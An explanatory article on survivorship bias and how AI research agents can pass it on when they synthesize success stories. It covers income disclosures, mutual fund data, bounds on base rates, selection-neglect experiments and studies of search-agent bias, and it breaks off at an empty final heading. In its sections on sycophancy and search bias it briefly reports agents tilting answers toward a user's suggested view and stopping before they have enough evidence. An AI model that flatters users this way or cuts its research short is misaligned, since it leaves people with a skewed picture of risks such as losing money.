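# Survivorship bias when AI research assistants synthesize success stories

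## Why success stories mislead, and where a research agent meets them

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a method, an investment or a career by the cases that succeeded when the cases that failed are no longer visible. It is an old problem in statistics and finance, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because people ask research agents whether something works. These agents are language models that plan searches, read web pages and write a cited report, and companies often sell them as "deep research".

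Suppose a woman wants to earn money on the side by joining a multi-level marketing company, whose unsalaried participants sell its products and recruit more participants. She asks a research agent whether this works. The agent will probably find the company's own page about the opportunity, with a table of earnings. It may also find a video by a top seller, a blog post by someone who left an office job for this, and a forum thread where sellers compare experiences.

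An income table may be accurate and still leave out everyone who earned nothing. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Multi-Level Marketing Income Disclosure Statements* (Hudson, Dickey and colleagues, 2024) reproduced one in which average annual income ranged from $250.80 at the lowest rank to $331,193.58 at the highest. A footnote limited the figures to sellers who had received a payment.

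### The missing denominator

A success story is a report of a good outcome, such as a forum post, testimonial or vendor's case study, by the person or firm that had the outcome or profits from it. A set of stories has a selection effect when a case's chance of coming to light is related to its outcome. Survivorship bias is the selection effect in which successes stay visible and failures disappear. To correct for it, a reader needs the denominator, which is the number of people or firms that tried, including those nobody heard from. The base rate is the share of them that succeeded.

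Another firm's statement in the FTC staff's collection shows how much a success rate depends on who is counted. Its table put just over 80% of sellers in the lowest rank, with an average income of $528 a year, so about one seller in five had climbed higher. A block of text above the table disclosed that it left out the 52% of participants who had earned no commission. With them included, fewer than one in ten had climbed above the lowest rank.

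Mutual funds are the classic example. A database that lists only the funds open today overstates what investors earned, because funds tend to disappear as a result of poor performance (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996, *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*). Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 US equity funds from 1962 to 1995, including 725 that had disappeared by the end of the period. The vanished funds had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. Leaving them out inflated average annual performance by 0.07% in one-year samples and by about 1% in samples longer than 15 years. The error grows with the length of the sample because funds tend to close after several bad years, so a longer period gives more of the poor performers time to disappear.

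Funds are a mild case of survivorship bias. About two thirds of them survived, and a patient researcher can find most of the rest in old records, though Carhart and colleagues could find no returns for 53 funds. With a side business, the company may know how many people signed up and quit, but outsiders mostly don't.

### What a research agent does with a question

*Deep Research*, a survey of these systems by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the work into four parts. The agent breaks the question into smaller queries, gathers information, manages a memory of what it has found, and writes the answer with its sources attached. It repeats this loop several times, and what it has just read shapes the next query. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes commercial and open-source agents as converging on the same cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing.

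*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces a research agent's tools to three: search, fetch and stop. A search returns a list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and only a fetch returns the page itself. So the agent decides which pages to open based on a title and a line or two of text.

The agent then takes notes, and in some systems the model that writes the report works only from those notes. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes one such design. A coordinating agent hands out tasks, each with a query and a short description of what to look for. Reader agents extract matching passages from the pages, another agent compiles them into a mini-report, and a writer agent produces the final text from the mini-reports.

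### Three filters between the outcome and the report

A story passes three filters before it reaches the user: somebody chooses to report it, a platform or search engine ranks it, and the agent opens and keeps it.

The best evidence on the first filter concerns firms. FTC staff looked at the websites of more than 600 multi-level marketing companies and found public income statements on only 79. A later round yielded 70 statements with usable figures. Of these, 11 clearly counted all participants, 29 left out everyone who had not earned commissions or similar income, 24 left out participants whom the firm classed as inactive or the like, and six were unclear. The staff read the fine print and found that the vast majority of participants had received $1,000 or less in a year, in most cases before expenses. The FTC also reported that most participants in at least 17 of the firms made no money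 at all.

Individuals filter themselves less formally. A seller who wants recruits has a reason to post about a good month, while one who gave up has moved on. Anger also makes people write, so a complaints forum can overrepresent failures. The value of a collection of stories depends on the reporting ratio, which is how many times more likely people are to report a success than a failure. This ratio is hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave nothing to count. Scientific publishing has a similar bias. Lee (2026) argues in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that journals systematically filter out negative results and that language models inherit the skew from the papers in their training data.

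The second stage is ranking. For *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for 90 days on commercial questions, most of them about home internet in the United States. They then replayed the questions through ChatGPT and Gemini to observe the searches. Every page that ChatGPT cited had come back from its own search. Among pages of the same website, those with a paragraph that closely matched the users' questions drew more citations, about 15% per standard deviation of match. This favors a company that writes a page around the question recruits ask over someone who quit after four months and has little reason to write one.

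Engines differ considerably in whose pages they cite. On the home-internet questions, ChatGPT gave 64% of its citations to the providers' own websites, whereas Gemini gave 83% to third parties, including 13% to Reddit. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) reports that Google's ordinary results and its AI Overviews feature Reddit, Quora and Facebook prominently, while Search GPT leans towards encyclopedias and news agencies. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) examined agents that write full reports. Across 176 questions, pages that any member of the public can write or edit, such as forum threads and wikis, made up 17–23% of the web addresses that three open agents retrieved and 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research. Whether the would-be seller mostly sees the company's stories or strangers' stories therefore depends partly on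 which product she uses.

The agent's own reading is the last filter. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited 3. It cited 44% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20. At equal rank, a brand's own page had 1.7 times the odds of being cited, and a Reddit thread had only 0.3 times. This is bad for the would-be seller, because a forum thread is one of the few places where someone who quit can answer someone who stayed. However, Chen and Koudas ran small models and did not grade the pages as favourable or unfavourable, so their figures show how selective this filter is but not whether it favours success stories.

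Note-taking can also introduce survivorship bias. A reader agent told to find "typical earnings" might report the $528 but omit the sentence about the 52% who earned nothing. A writer working only from those notes can't detect the omission.

A skew can also enter before the first search, through what the model learned in training. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that if training text mostly covers large, well-known and surviving firms, a model learns a picture of the world conditional on survival. The paper does not measure this effect, but Chen and Koudas measured how a model's memory affects its searches. When ChatGPT's model could already name a brand for a question without searching, it wrote that brand into its queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. Firms that folded early and left little text behind are unlikely to be added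 to queries this way.

### What five selected examples did to people's bets

*Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) measured how much success stories influence people who know that the stories are a selection.

They recruited 1,650 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them about "unicorns", startups valued above $1 billion. One group saw five unicorns, each with a founder who had graduated from college. A second group saw five with founders who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of examples used the same companies (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), because each had both a graduate and a dropout among its founders. Only the founders and one introductory sentence differed. In that sentence, participants read that some people believe graduates, or dropouts,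 are more likely to build a unicorn. The next sentence was a warning that not everyone agrees and that plenty of examples point the other way.

Participants then answered comprehension questions, including one about why these examples were in the table. The correct answer was that the experimenters had picked them for having graduate (or dropout) founders. Lifchits and colleagues excluded anyone who got a comprehension question wrong or did not accept how the payout worked, which left 1,317 people.

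Each participant then bet on either an unnamed graduate founder or an unnamed dropout founder, and would win $1, twice the basic fee, if that founder's company became a unicorn. Participants were told that both founders would come from a representative database that excluded the five examples.

| Participants saw | Number of people | Bet on the graduate | At least "fairly confident" | Gave a causal explanation |
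|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate founders | 451 | 87% | 85% | 49% |
| No examples | 460 | 47% | 74% | 66% |
| Dropout founders | 406 | 32% | 78% | 32% |

The bets of the two groups that saw examples differed by 55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 49 to 60). Compared with seeing no examples, seeing graduate examples shifted the bets by 40 points, and seeing dropout examples shifted them by 15 points in the opposite direction.

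A forced choice can exaggerate a small change of mind, because a slight preference is enough to change a bet. The confidence ratings mostly address this concern. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the dropout group averaged −21 and the graduate group 45. Few participants seem to have guessed what the experimenters wanted and answered accordingly, since coders found that motive in at most 3.1% of the written justifications in any group.

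The materials gave no reason why schooling should matter, but many people supplied one, such as that finishing college takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative. In the graduate group, 85% of the explanations favoured graduates, compared with 38% in the dropout group. People who had seen no examples gave explanations most often, so the examples seem to have influenced which explanations people gave more than whether they gave one.

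The right response was to ignore the examples. By Bayes' theorem, a dropout is the better bet only if dropouts are more common among successful founders than among founders in general:

$$p(\text{dropout}\mid\text{success}) > p(\text{dropout})$$

A representative sample of successes would help with the left-hand side, but five founders picked because they dropped out cannot. All five would be dropouts whether dropouts made up 2% or 90% of successful founders.

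Lifchits and colleagues call this selecting twice, once on the outcome and once on the feature. In their illustration, a story presents five successes, four of which share a feature. Only 6 of all 17 successes have that feature, and when the failures are included, it is associated with failure. A vendor's case studies can involve the same double selection, because the vendor chooses which customers to present and chooses to highlight their use of its product.

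The experiment found a very large effect despite the warning, but it can't show how much the warning helped. Everyone in the analysis had acknowledged that the examples were selected, and no group saw them without the disclosure.

### Why checking the citations does not help

Nothing in those examples was false. Lifchits and colleagues point out that the material would pass a conventional fact check, and the same can be true of a research agent's report. Suppose the would-be seller receives a report built on six sellers' stories, and each link leads to a story exactly as the agent described it. If she signs up and loses money, she was misled because the report left out other sellers, and no citation leads to them. The report can honestly add that the stories may be unrepresentative, but the founders experiment gives little reason to expect that caveat to undo the effect of six vivid examples.

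Survivorship bias is distinct from fabrication and sycophancy. An agent fabricates when it invents a seller, a figure or a source, and comparing its answer with the page exposes the invention. An agent is sycophantic when it tilts its answer towards what the user seems to want to hear. The would-be seller may have no preference, or may hope for a reason to say no, and the agent will still draw on lopsided pages. These faults can occur together, since a sycophantic agent may stop at the first good stories when the user's question sounds hopeful. But an agent that neither fabricates nor flatters would copy the earnings table correctly and still mislead her unless it looked for the people missing from the table.

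## Working out what a set of success stories can show

Suppose the agent researching the side business finds a forum where sellers report how their first year went. It counts 29 posts, 20 from people who made a profit and 9 from people who lost money. That looks like a success rate of 69%.

The forum could look like this even if nine out of ten sellers lost money. Say 1,000 people tried the business and 100 made a profit. If 20% of those 100 posted about it and 1% of the other 900 did, the forum would have 20 posts from sellers who made a profit and 9 from sellers who didn't.

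### From posts to a base rate

Let $N$ people try a method, and let $p$ be the base rate. A person who succeeds reports it with probability $a$, and a person who fails reports it with probability $b$. On average there will be $Npa$ reports of success and $N(1-p)b$ reports of failure. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of success among the reports. If $s$ is the share of reports that describe a success, then

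$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The odds of success among reports equal the true odds times the reporting ratio, $a/b$. On the forum, true odds of 1 to 9 and a reporting ratio of 20 give odds of 20 to 9 among reports.

$N$ drops out of the formula, so reading more posts of the same kind doesn't help. With 29 posts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 51% to 83%. With 290 posts in the same proportions, it would run from 63% to 74%, and the agent would be more confident in a figure that is still almost seven times too high.

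The reporting ratio can cover every step from the seller's outcome to the agent's notes. Suppose profitable sellers are five times as likely to post, the search engine is twice as likely to return a profitable seller's post, and the agent is twice as likely to keep it. The reporting ratio is then 5 × 2 × 2 = 20, although neither the search engine nor the agent was very strongly biased.

To get from the posts back to the base rate, divide the odds among the posts by the reporting ratio and turn the result into a share. For the forum's 20 successes and 9 failures:

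| Reporting ratio | Implied base rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 69% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 4% |

The decision may not require an exact reporting ratio. If the would-be seller wants at least a one-in-four chance of a profit, the agent only needs to judge whether the ratio is above or below about 6.7. It can sometimes make a reasonable guess, for instance if the company rewards sellers for recruiting and its moderators delete complaints.

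Epidemiologists make the same correction. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people who have a disease and a sample of people who don't, so sick people are heavily overrepresented by design. *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies* (King and Zeng, 2002) gives the standard adjustment for a logistic regression on such data, which is to subtract from the intercept the logarithm of the factor by which the sampling raised the odds of disease. That factor is the same quantity as the reporting ratio, and calculating it requires the share of the whole population that has the disease.

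Case-control studies can still compare groups when nobody knows that share, and the same method works for stories. Suppose a rival company's forum has 8 posts from profitable sellers and 18 from unprofitable ones. If the reporting ratio is the same on both forums, it cancels out, and the true odds of a profit are five times as high at the original company. But the ratios may differ. If only one company pays its sellers for testimonials, the comparison may mostly measure the payments.

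All of this assumes that the 20 and the 9 are accurate, meaning that each post comes from a different person, the posts are honest and the outcomes are final. A seller who posts after a good second month and quits in the ninth month is wrongly counted as a success, and adjusting for the reporting ratio doesn't correct that error.

### When the reporting ratio is unknown

Usually nobody has measured the reporting ratio. Suppose the agent knows only that 1,000 people tried the business and that 29 of them posted, 20 of whom succeeded. The base rate could be anywhere from 2.0% (20 in 1,000), if the other 971 all failed, to 99.1% (991 in 1,000), if they all succeeded.

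The economist Charles Manski built much of the theory behind this kind of calculation, which economists call partial identification. Instead of choosing assumptions strong enough to produce a single estimate, the researcher reports every value that the data and some stated assumptions allow. The general result appears in Manski (2003), *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*. If $h$ is the share of people heard from, the base rate must satisfy

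$$hs \le p \le hs+(1-h)$$

The width of the range is simply the share of people who stayed silent, here 97.1 percentage points.

The method gives useful answers when most people respond. *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) applies it to a US survey that set out to follow 6,812 young people. By 1991, 18.4% of them were missing from the employment data, and 78% of those who answered had jobs. The employment rate for the whole group therefore lay between 63.6%, if none of the missing people had jobs, and 82.1%, if all of them did. Sampling uncertainty was small compared with this range. Horowitz and Manski credit the idea to Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey, who used such bounds in 1954 to examine the Kinsey report on sexual behavior.

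They also show that a conventional correction can rest on a strange assumption that is easy to miss. The survey came with weights meant to compensate for nonresponse, and applying them gave an employment rate of 79.6%. That rate is right only if 86.7% of the missing people had jobs, well above the rate among those who answered. Other research on the same survey had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be employed. An agent that adjusts 69% to a precise-looking 18% should show the reader the same kind of check, because the 18% is only as reliable as the guess that the reporting ratio is 10.

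A weak assumption can still narrow the range a lot. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a similar problem early in the pandemic, when only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Without any assumption about the untested, the test results revealed almost nothing about how many people had caught the virus. But tests went mainly to people with symptoms or known contacts, so they could safely assume that infection was no more common among the untested than among the tested. Using that assumption and a plausible range for the tests' accuracy, they put the infection rate in Illinois between 0.1% and 51.7%.

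The equivalent assumption for the forum is that silent sellers succeeded no more often than those who posted. This assumption narrows the range from 2.0–99.1% to 2.0–69%. It is quite plausible for a forum full of recruiters, but much less so for a complaints board, where silent sellers may well have done better than those who posted.

If the agent can also defend limits on the reporting ratio, the range shrinks further. For example, a ratio between 5 and 50 puts the base rate between 4% and 31%. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) studies a more general version, in which each person's chance of entering the sample is unknown but lies between two fixed limits. It builds on a method that Aronow and Lee proposed in 2013, and tightens the bounds by making assumptions about the shape of the distribution of outcomes.

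Manski calls this trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility": the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion. A single number and a range calculated without any assumptions are both poor answers to the would-be seller's question. A better answer is a range based on one or two assumptions that she can judge for herself.

Even a rough estimate of how many people tried is useful. Because 20 sellers reported a profit, the base rate is at least 2% if 1,000 people tried, but that minimum drops to 0.02% if 100,000 did. If the agent has no idea how many people tried, the minimum is practically zero.

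### The best of a thousand customers

A vendor's case study needs a different calculation because the vendor picked the customer from a list. This calculation estimates how good the best customer's results would look if the product did nothing.

Suppose a company sells software to 1,000 businesses whose sales growth follows a normal distribution. The probability that all 1,000 fall below $x$ standard deviations above the mean is $\Phi(x)^{1000}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single one does. At $x=3.2$ this is about one half, so the best customer's growth will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, even if the software is useless.

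If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the vendor can truthfully publish a case study of a customer that beat the average by 32 points. It can publish several such stories, since the fifth-best customer would still be about 26 points above average.

Now suppose the software works and adds 2 points to every customer's growth. The best customer would be about 34 points ahead instead of 32. But the best result varies by three or four points from one group of 1,000 customers to another by luck, so a reader can hardly tell from the case study whether the software works.

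The more customers a vendor has, the better its best result is likely to be by chance. If results are normally distributed, the best of 10 customers would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. The same result is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from a bigger vendor, though bigger vendors usually look more trustworthy. Real business results tend to include more extreme values than a normal distribution does, so the best customer would stand out even further by chance.

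### Risky methods look good among survivors

The best result also depends on how widely results vary. If a method leaves the average unchanged but doubles the standard deviation to 20 points, the best of 1,000 users will be about 65 points ahead instead of 32. Collecting only top results therefore favors methods whose results vary widely.

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) showed that the problem extends to ordinary survivors. A risky practice unrelated to performance among all companies can appear to improve it among those still in business.

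Suppose a cautious strategy and a bold one both have an average return of zero, with standard deviations of 10% and 20% respectively, and any firm that loses more than 15% closes. About 7% of the cautious firms close, and the rest have an average return of 1.4%. Among the bold firms, 23% close and the rest average 7.8%. Somebody who surveyed every surviving firm, without cherry-picking, would wrongly conclude that the bold strategy has a higher average return.

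In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) describes how Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had started several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought these traits were "also necessary in order to fail spectacularly". Someone who gives up early on a bad idea, or can't persuade anyone to fund it, loses much less money.

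Extreme success can even be a bad sign. Denrell and Liu showed in 2012 that where success breeds further success, the top performers are not the ones with the highest expected skill, because an extreme result suggests that early luck snowballed. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) treats this as the strongest of several reasons to doubt that outstanding results reflect merit. In milder cases, success above a certain level stops indicating greater skill, for instance because everyone still competing is already good. The would-be seller may therefore do better to copy a moderately successful seller than the company's star, particularly since the star's income depends on a network of recruits that grows by itself.

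### Whether the method made the difference

Even a perfect base rate doesn't show that a method works. Suppose 1,000 job seekers hire a career coach, and the agent traces all of them and finds that 600 had a job within six months. This figure has no survivorship bias. But if 580 out of 1,000 similar job seekers found work in the same time without a coach, the coach helped about 2 people in 100.

A low base rate can hide a large effect. If 10% of smokers who try a method quit, and only 2% of similar smokers quit without it, the method makes quitting five times as likely.

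Finding out whether a method causes success requires comparing people who tried it with otherwise similar people who did not. Similar people are hard to find. For example, people who pay for a coach may be more determined or more desperate than other job seekers, and either could affect how soon they find work. Random assignment solves this problem, which is why a randomized trial with 200 participants can be more informative than thousands of testimonials.

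How much a comparison group matters depends on the question. Nobody earns commissions from a multi-level marketing company without joining it, so the share of sellers who make a profit tells a would-be seller nearly all she needs to know. She would still want to know what she could earn from another side job in the same hours. For a headache remedy, a comparison group is essential because most headaches go away without treatment.

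### How people handle a selected sample

This arithmetic is not difficult, yet the people who bet on founders in Lifchits and colleagues' experiment followed examples they knew were handpicked. Economists call this error selection neglect and have studied it in simpler settings where they can calculate the right answer.

Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate the average of six numbers a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side of 100 they had guessed, adding others only if there were fewer than three of these. Everyone had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

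In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The median answer was 120. In a control group, the computer displayed a 70 in place of each missing number, and the median answer was 110, so people could calculate the average when they saw all six entries.

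The median does not show how divided people were. Enke estimated each person's usual approach and found that 60% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. People did not improve after practicing on six earlier tasks with feedback. An on-screen hint to remember the numbers they couldn't see reduced neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of the missing numbers.

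López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, ran an experiment that amounts to a reporting ratio of 10. Each participant had a virtual urn in which 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls were red, with equal probability. In each of ten rounds the computer drew five balls and showed every red one, but each blue one with a probability of only 10%. Participants then guessed the share of red balls. There were 62 people in each of three groups:

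- One group knew the exact rule. They guessed 60% red in 31% of cases, close to the correct frequency of one third.
- Another group knew that some draws were missing but not which. They guessed 60% red in 53% of cases.
- The last group heard nothing about missing draws and guessed 60% red in 57% of cases.

The vague warning made no statistically significant difference. All three groups were about equally confident, and they grew more confident over the ten rounds. Some people in the two uninformed groups saw almost only red balls, which should have been a clue, since they knew that no urn was more than 60% red.

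The group that knew the rule had an easier job than a research agent does. They knew that the computer drew five balls each time and showed every red one, so they could count the missing blue ones exactly. Enke's participants also knew the rule, but many still made mistakes. Task difficulty may explain the difference, because Enke found more neglect when the numbers were harder to average, even though the missing ones were just as easy to infer.

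*Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) also found selection neglect in an investment game where people could learn from the outcomes of others. The bias was worse when those others were more sophisticated, as one would expect if skilled investors avoid bad projects, so the visible results come from an unusually good selection.

These experiments suggest what an agent should tell its reader. A caveat such as "These accounts may not be representative" is much like the vague warning in the urn experiment. A statement such as "971 of the 1,000 people who tried this never posted, and if successful sellers were 20 times as likely to post as the others, about one in ten made a profit" reminds the reader of the missing people and gives a rule for correcting the figure.

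### When a few stories are enough

A single confirmed success proves that something is possible. If the would-be seller asks whether anyone has ever replaced a full salary this way, one seller with verifiable accounts is enough to answer yes, whatever the reporting ratio. Similarly, one confirmed failure refutes a guarantee that the method always works.

Stories also contain details that base rates don't. A seller may describe how she found her first customers, how much stock she had to buy and how many months passed before she earned anything. The agent can use these details to explain how the business works and what to ask the company. But survivors mostly describe obstacles they overcame. The problems that make people quit, such as unsold stock and credit card bills, are more likely to appear in the accounts of those who quit.

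A few reports can be enough when the reader can easily check the method herself. If three strangers write that changing a setting stops a program from crashing, she can change it, see whether the crashes stop, and change it back. It hardly matters how many people tried this and didn't report the result. If the reports are about joining a company that requires her to buy stock, testing them is much more expensive.

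A set of stories can also be enough to estimate the base rate when few people are missing from it. If only 32 people had ever tried the side business, the same 29 posts would show that the base rate was between 62.5% and 72%, whatever happened to the other three. This can happen with a new product with only a few customers, or a rare medical procedure for which every use is recorded.

Finally, stories are strong evidence when they point the opposite way from the expected selection bias. Suppose the forum had 9 posts from profitable sellers and 20 from unprofitable ones, even though the company encourages successful sellers to post and removes complaints. If successes are at least as likely as failures to appear there, the base rate of success is at most 31%. If they are five times as likely to appear, it is about 8%. The agent can then advise her against joining without knowing the reporting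 ratio, if she wants at least a one-in-three chance of making a profit.

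## Searching so that failures can turn up

The forum calculation started with 29 posts already collected. A research agent has to find its own posts, and what it reads first influences what it searches for next. Suppose its first search on the side business returns an interview with a top seller who owes her income to home parties. Its next query may be about running home parties, which will mostly bring up advice from people who still run them. After reading four encouraging pages that agree, the agent may conclude it knows enough and stop. The pages it has read are then a skewed sample even of those it could have found.

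### How early finds steer a search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in invented worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, where no model could answer from memory. In one experiment, the first results page held a document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and a neutral one. Listing the document for the wrong answer above the one for the right answer, instead of below it, made nine of the models 8 to 66 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer. When the models received all the evidence in full instead of having to search for it, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two tasks differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of searching caused the problem.

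In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. Accuracy fell by more than 40 points for two GPT-5.6 models, mainly because their searches returned documents that contradicted the suggestion much less often. Qwen3-Next's searches still found most of those documents, but it opened fewer of them, and its accuracy fell by 34 points. MiniMax M2.5 opened them almost as often as it did without the suggestion and still lost 21.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent could skew its results by repeating the user's suggestion in a query. The would-be seller may cause the same problem if she asks how people make a good income from this business.

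Agents can also persist with an unproductive line of search. Qwen3-Next found the productive line in every run when it started fresh, in 87% of runs after ten irrelevant steps, and in only 23.5% after ten steps toward a dead end. The effect was much smaller in most of the other models.

The early steps of a search matter more for some questions than for others. *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labeled the point at which failed searches first went wrong. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find, about 78% of failures began during early exploration, before the agent had a reliable direction, compared with about 6% on another benchmark, GAIA. Whether a business works is probably more like a BrowseComp question, because several directions look plausible at the start.

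Many agents also stop too soon. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in stores that controlled which products appeared first. On the hard version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying something from the first of 88 pages of results when the best product was on a later page. Stopping after a few acceptable results makes sense only if the first results are an unbiased sample. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, SeekBench, that in 76.5% of runs, search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence.

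Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet 18 times each. The agent that used Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all its reports from search results alone, although it had a tool for opening pages. It also worded its searches differently when the prompt asked for special attention to growth or to resilience.

### Correcting for what the agent chose to read

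Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, treat the agent's reading as a sample and try to correct it. They start from the candidate pool, the fixed set of documents an agent could have read on a question. Each document $i$ has a score $Y_i$ between −1 and 1, depending on which way its evidence points and how strongly. With $N$ documents in the pool, the target is their average score:

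$$\theta^*=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}Y_i$$

The simplest estimate, a plain average over the documents the agent read, is too high if the agent tends to pick favorable documents.

Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), begins with a prediction $m_i$ of every document's score, made before the search. The average prediction for the pool, $\bar m$, is a first estimate. Each document the agent reads then reveals how wrong its prediction was, and this error counts for more if the agent was unlikely to read that document:

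$$\hat\theta=\bar m+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Y_{J_t}-m_{J_t}}{N\,p_t\,s_t}$$

Here $J_t$ is the document the agent selects in round $t$, $T$ is the number of rounds the search runs, and $K$ is the maximum number of rounds. The agent's software has to log both $p_t$, the probability of selecting that document, and $s_t$, the probability that the search lasts until round $t$.

Suppose the pool has ten pages about the side business, five favorable (scored 1) and five unfavorable (scored −1), so the target is 0. The agent reads one page, with a 16% chance of picking each favorable page and a 4% chance of picking each unfavorable one. Over many runs, the plain average would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If every prediction is 0, the formula turns a favorable page into 1/(10 × 0.16) = 0.625 and an unfavorable one into −1/(10 × 0.04) = −2.5. Over many runs, these average 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0,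 which matches the target.

However, no single run in this example gives the right answer, and −2.5 isn't a possible score. CESS therefore moves the result partway back toward $\bar m$ and keeps it between −1 and 1. In the main experiment, CESS retained about 55% of the correction.

That experiment used 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark based on systematic reviews of medical studies, with 3,169 candidate studies. Two language models each ran a four-round search on every question three times, with the studies in their original order, with supporting evidence first and with opposing evidence first, for a total of 1,200 runs. Compared with the plain average, CESS reduced the average error by 9.2% and the difference between the supporting-first and opposing-first estimates by 39.4%.

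Xiao and colleagues also tried CESS on a public agent, Open Deep Research, replacing only its search tool. The agent investigated 36 debatable claims in 216 runs, searching a fixed collection of documents that supported or undermined them. Using the first two documents from each run, CESS reduced the error by 60.1% and sensitivity to order by 87.2%.

| Estimate | Error, medical reviews | Sensitivity to order, medical reviews | Error, public agent | Sensitivity to order, public agent |
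|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of documents read | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

The larger improvement is less impressive than it looks. Predictions made before the search accounted for almost all of the public agent's reduction in error. On the medical reviews, the full correction was less accurate than the plain average, because four documents are too few for such large weights. In a longer test on debatable claims, a simpler method moved the plain average three quarters of the way toward the typical result for other questions. Its error was smaller than that of CESS (0.243 against 0.310), but it was more sensitive to document order.

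The formula also breaks down if the agent had no chance of selecting some documents. CESS then gives a range. If a share $\rho$ of the pool is unreachable and the reachable documents have an average score of $\theta_+$, then

$$(1-\rho)\,\theta_+-\rho\;\le\;\theta^*\;\le\;(1-\rho)\,\theta_++\rho$$

Suppose pages are scored from −1 (unfavorable) to 1 (favorable), 40% are behind logins or paywalls, and the rest average 0.5. The reachable pages contribute 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the others could add or subtract up to 0.4, so the average for the pool is between −0.1 and 0.7. The pool as a whole might not be favorable, even though the pages the agent could reach clearly were. This reasoning is the same as Manski's bounds, applied to pages instead of people.

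### Why a corrected estimate can't measure the search

Comparing CESS's corrected estimates won't show a developer how much a search engine's ranking influences an agent. Suppose the documents the agent reads average 0.6 with favorable pages first and −0.4 with unfavorable pages first, and CESS corrects both figures to about 0.1. The corrected estimates agree because both describe the same pool, even though the ranking changed the average of what the agent read by one point.

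Xiao and colleagues prove in general that if a method gives the right average for the pool under every search policy, comparing its results can't reveal what changing the policy did. Measuring that effect requires running the agent under both policies. In 4,800 runs, they varied whether documents were chosen by the agent or at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search was fixed at ten rounds. For the two models, the differences between corrected estimates had rank correlations of only 0.27 and 0.24 with the measured effect of letting the agent choose documents. A developer who wants to know whether a new prompt makes an agent read more about failures should therefore compare what it reads with and without the prompt.

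### When the pool itself is missing the failures

The most serious limitation of CESS is that it estimates the average of a pool that may be biased. Xiao and colleagues state that their target describes only the specified pool, not the whole web or the truth of the matter.

If each profitable seller scores 1 and each unprofitable one scores −1, the 29 forum posts average 0.38. A perfect correction that treated those posts as the whole pool would also return 0.38. But the average for all 1,000 sellers is −0.8, because only 100 of them made a profit. No weighting of the posts can reveal this, because the other 971 sellers didn't post.

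The medical questions were a favorable case because systematic reviewers deliberately look for every relevant study. For a side business, the material is usually whatever the search engine returns. CESS could show whether an agent read that material fairly, but the would-be seller also needs to know how it came to exist.

### Where the pages come from

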